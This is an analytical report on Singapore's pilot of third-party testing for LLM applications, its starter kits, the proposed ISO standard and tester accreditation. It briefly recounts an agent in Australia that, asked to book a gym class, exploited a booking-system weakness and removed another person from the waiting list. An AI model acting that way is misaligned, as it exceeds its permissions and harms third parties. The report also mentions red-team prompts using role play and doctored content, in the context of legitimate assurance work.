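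Testers also had trouble finding or creating suitable test data in 13 of the 17 cases. They used ready-made benchmarks in only five, mainly for general risks such as toxic content, since a public benchmark can't test whether a chatbot gets a company's internal rules right. More often they simulated unusual situations (ten cases) or put together data for the specific application being tested (nine).

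Advai first tested CheckMate, the scam-checking service, with 300 prompts from one public set of attacks and 100 from another, which gave a quick first impression. It then used 386 custom prompts, written by hand, with tricks such as role play and doctored content. IMDA concluded that tests written for the service were essential for finding its particular weaknesses.

Most testers used an LLM as a judge, asking it to score each answer against a set of criteria. Most also used human reviewers. (The foundation's text lists LLM judges in 14 cases and human reviewers in 13, while its table has the numbers the other way round.) An LLM can mark thousands of answers that no expert would have time to read. But its scores depend heavily on how the tester words the instructions, and its errors can go unnoticed, so most testers checked its scores against human judgement.

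Experts also had to help choose the risks, define the measures, label the test data and interpret the results. Companies knew in theory that they should involve experts early, but the foundation found that they underestimated how much expert time this would take.

One of the foundation's smaller examples, the "faithfulness" measure, matters a great deal for future standards. Some versions count a claim as faithful if the documents support it, and others if the documents merely don't contradict it. Suppose a company's leave policy doesn't mention adoption, and its helpdesk tells an employee that adoptive parents get 12 weeks. The answer fails under the first definition but passes under the second, so two testers could report faithfulness scores for the same helpdesk that measure different things.

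### How much the findings can support

Participants asked for standards under which two testers would get the same result from the same system. The pilot couldn't show how much testers' results differ now, because each pair chose its own risks, data and measures. Two applications had two testers each, but the firms at Changi Airport mostly looked for different problems. AIDX and Aiquris also seem to have divided the work on ultra mAInds' document search. The foundation could have asked two firms to test one application separately for the same risk, then published how closely their results agreed without revealing the scores.

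Small tests would have made agreement difficult in any case. If an application fails on 5% of prompts, a tester who uses 200 prompts will usually measure a failure rate between 2% and 8%. Two competent testers with the same method could therefore report quite different figures by chance.

The participants were also volunteers, and companies that let an outsider test their product and agree to a case study about it are probably more careful than most. Some findings may still apply to other companies. If even these participants lacked suitable test data, others probably lack it too. But the pilot can't show how common any kind of failure is, or whether an average company would find a test worth paying for.

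Outsiders can't check most of the results either, because the case studies mostly leave them out. This is partly defensible, since the organisers set out to learn how companies test and never offered a certificate. A bank or hospital might well have refused to take part if it had to publish its failures. Someone writing guidance can also learn a lot from how a test was planned without knowing the score. The missing results matter more for the pilot's advice on which methods to prefer than for its advice on planning, because readers can't see whether methods such as simulated conversations found more serious errors than benchmarks did.

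### The starter kit and the proposed ISO standard

The pilot's clearest contribution to standards came through IMDA's Starter Kit for LLM applications. IMDA published a draft at the same time as the pilot's results and took comments until 25 June 2025, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. IMDA had probably written much of the draft while the tests were still running. The draft covered four risks. IMDA received feedback from more than 60 companies, added biased decisions as a fifth risk, and released version 1.0 in January 2026.

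IMDA also drew on industry workshops, two government technology agencies and published research, but the pilot clearly influenced the kit. The kit includes case studies from the pilot, and in it IMDA advises developers to test an application's outputs and then its components, much as SoftServe did at Changi General Hospital. IMDA also warns that an application with 99% accuracy may be unacceptable if the other 1% of its answers are dangerous, and that developers shouldn't quietly change a threshold to get a pass. It leaves the question of how to compare results from different applications to future work.

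Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI systems that take in and produce text. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the British standards body's notice of the proposal, describes current methods as fragmented and calls for consistent tests with comparable results. This is close to what the pilot's participants wanted. However, the standard would set out what a good test has to address without fixing details such as a minimum number of prompts, so two testers could both follow it and still run tests of very different sizes.

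The proposal is not yet a standard. Work on it began on 12 September 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the project from the German standards body DIN. A working group had prepared a draft by mid-2026, but ISO still listed the proposal at stage 20.00, where a new project enters the work programme. The planned result is a Technical Specification, which ISO uses for subjects that aren't ready for a full international standard.

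The pilot contributed to the proposal indirectly. According to TechNode Global, IMDA said in April 2026 that the proposal builds on AI Verify, the starter kit and the sandbox. The pilot fed into the starter kit and the sandbox, but the statement of purpose that BSI published mentions Project Moonshot and not the pilot.

### The gap on agents

Only three of the pilot's 17 applications used an LLM to run an agent, software that carries out a task in several steps and can act on other systems. The foundation had to use a fraud investigation tool from outside the pilot for its worked example of how to test an agent. The small number of agents was understandable in early 2025. *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* (Teo, 2026) says that agents had "barely crept into the conversation" at the Paris summit. By the time of that speech, companies were increasingly using agents, but the January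 starter kit had left them to a later version.

IMDA released a separate Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems on 14 October 2026. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that the kit covers which tools an agent uses, what information it accesses, what it decides along the way and whether it stays within its permissions. Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, described an agent in Australia that, when asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place might have passed that agent.

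AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists four steps in the new kit: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and the agent's logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Because of the pilot, the foundation had already recommended looking inside an application and said this would be essential for agents. But most of the experience behind the new kit came later. IMDA drew on the sandbox, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and consultations with more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Singtel.

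### Did the pilot help to build a market?

The pilot's introductions may not have turned deployers into paying customers. At least some of the tests were free, and the main report doesn't cover whether any deployer planned to pay for further testing.

The sandbox is the best evidence that interest continued. Its first members had signed up by the time the pilot's results came out, and the organisers opened it on 7 July 2025. It now accepts agents as well as other generative AI applications, and each pair has three months to finish its tests and write a case study. But the AI Verify Foundation's page about it gives no figures for paid contracts, which would be a better sign of a growing market than the number of participants.

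The sandbox's terms also limit how far it can grow into a market for testing. The organisers must learn something new from each application, so a company with an ordinary helpdesk chatbot might not qualify, even though testing firms need many ordinary customers.

#### What accreditation covers

Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). On 14 October, Ng named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five names appear among the pilot's testers, and together they worked on nine of its 17 applications. The match is less certain for PwC, because the main report does not specify which of PwC's national firms did the testing, and a UK partner wrote the firm's contribution.

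The pilot probably helped these firms build the track record that the programme requires, but the overlap doesn't prove it. The programme also requires a commitment to do business in Singapore, which favours firms already active there. The foundation had proposed accreditation in 2024, before the pilot, and it credited insights from the sandbox when it announced the programme.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* explains the terms. The foundation checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the starter kit. It also assesses the firm's standing, finances and capacity to do the work. Firms pay no fee and must renew their accreditation after 12 months. They may get introductions to potential customers. Ng stressed that accreditation is for specific skills, so an accredited firm isn't necessarily competent to test every type of AI system.

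Accreditation doesn't certify the applications a firm tests. The foundation warns buyers that an assessment covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time, and that they remain responsible for any remaining risk. Risks from integration with third-party systems are also outside the scope. This exclusion is awkward because the organisers had justified testing whole applications partly by pointing to the failures that such connections can cause.

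The UK government had found that buyers had no reliable way to judge the quality of a tester's work. The accreditation programme gives them one, which matchmaking could not do. The programme also suggests that Singapore's view of the market had changed. In 2025 Teo said testers needed to find demand. A year later the AI Verify Foundation described the supply of technical testing as "nascent" and said businesses had difficulty choosing a qualified firm.

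#### Independence and demand

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue that outside assessors reduce conflicts of interest, which makes them more credible than a company's own staff. The pilot's testers met their basic definition of a third party, but an outside firm may still test leniently if the client could hire it again. Kim and colleagues also want assessors to examine how an organisation builds and manages a system as well as what the system produces, so by their standard the pilot's technical tests were only part of assurance.

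Accreditation could help with independence, as the foundation wanted in its 2024 framework. But the assessment criteria it published before the launch were technical competence, good standing, finances, operations and business scope, with no separate check on independence. The foundation may also have a conflict of interest, because Resaro is one of its premier members, according to IMDA, and the original premier members were there to set its direction. There is no sign that Resaro got special treatment, but a separate accreditor would avoid this possible conflict.

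Demand may be a harder problem. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias lists a lack of standards, professionalisation and incentives among general problems of AI assurance. Singapore's starter kits and accreditation programme address the first two. For incentives, Teo still relied in 2026 on the argument that a company offering strong assurance of safety will stand out from its competitors. That works only if customers can tell which companies offer it, and the pilot let companies keep their scores private. Customers may learn something from an accredited tester's name, but a company could use a good tester and still get a bad result.

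### What changed in Project Moonshot and other tools

In May 2025 the foundation promised to build the pilot's findings and the starter kit into its plans for Moonshot, but it didn't name specific features. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* describes the clearest change since then, a set of ready-made tests for the four risks in the draft kit. A developer connects Moonshot to an application, picks a risk such as data disclosure and chooses how many prompts to run. An LLM judges the answers and Moonshot gives an overall grade from A to E, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*. The pilot contributed to these tests through the starter kit, but the foundation hasn't linked them to particular pilot cases.

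The new tests fit some of the pilot's lessons better than others. The pilot's testers used benchmarks less than any other type of test, and IMDA acknowledges that a public benchmark for data leaks can't cover the particular records an application holds. Moonshot should become more useful for local risks as IMDA adds its planned benchmarks on Singaporean law, facts and harmful content, which were still in development in January 2026.

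There is even less evidence about commercial tools. Testers who used their own platforms had a chance to find faults and fix them, but the foundation didn't report which products changed as a result. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained that testing is costly and complex for organisations without much LLM expertise or a large security budget. Moonshot is open-source, which helps with the cost, but users still have to provide access to an LLM judge for tests that need one.
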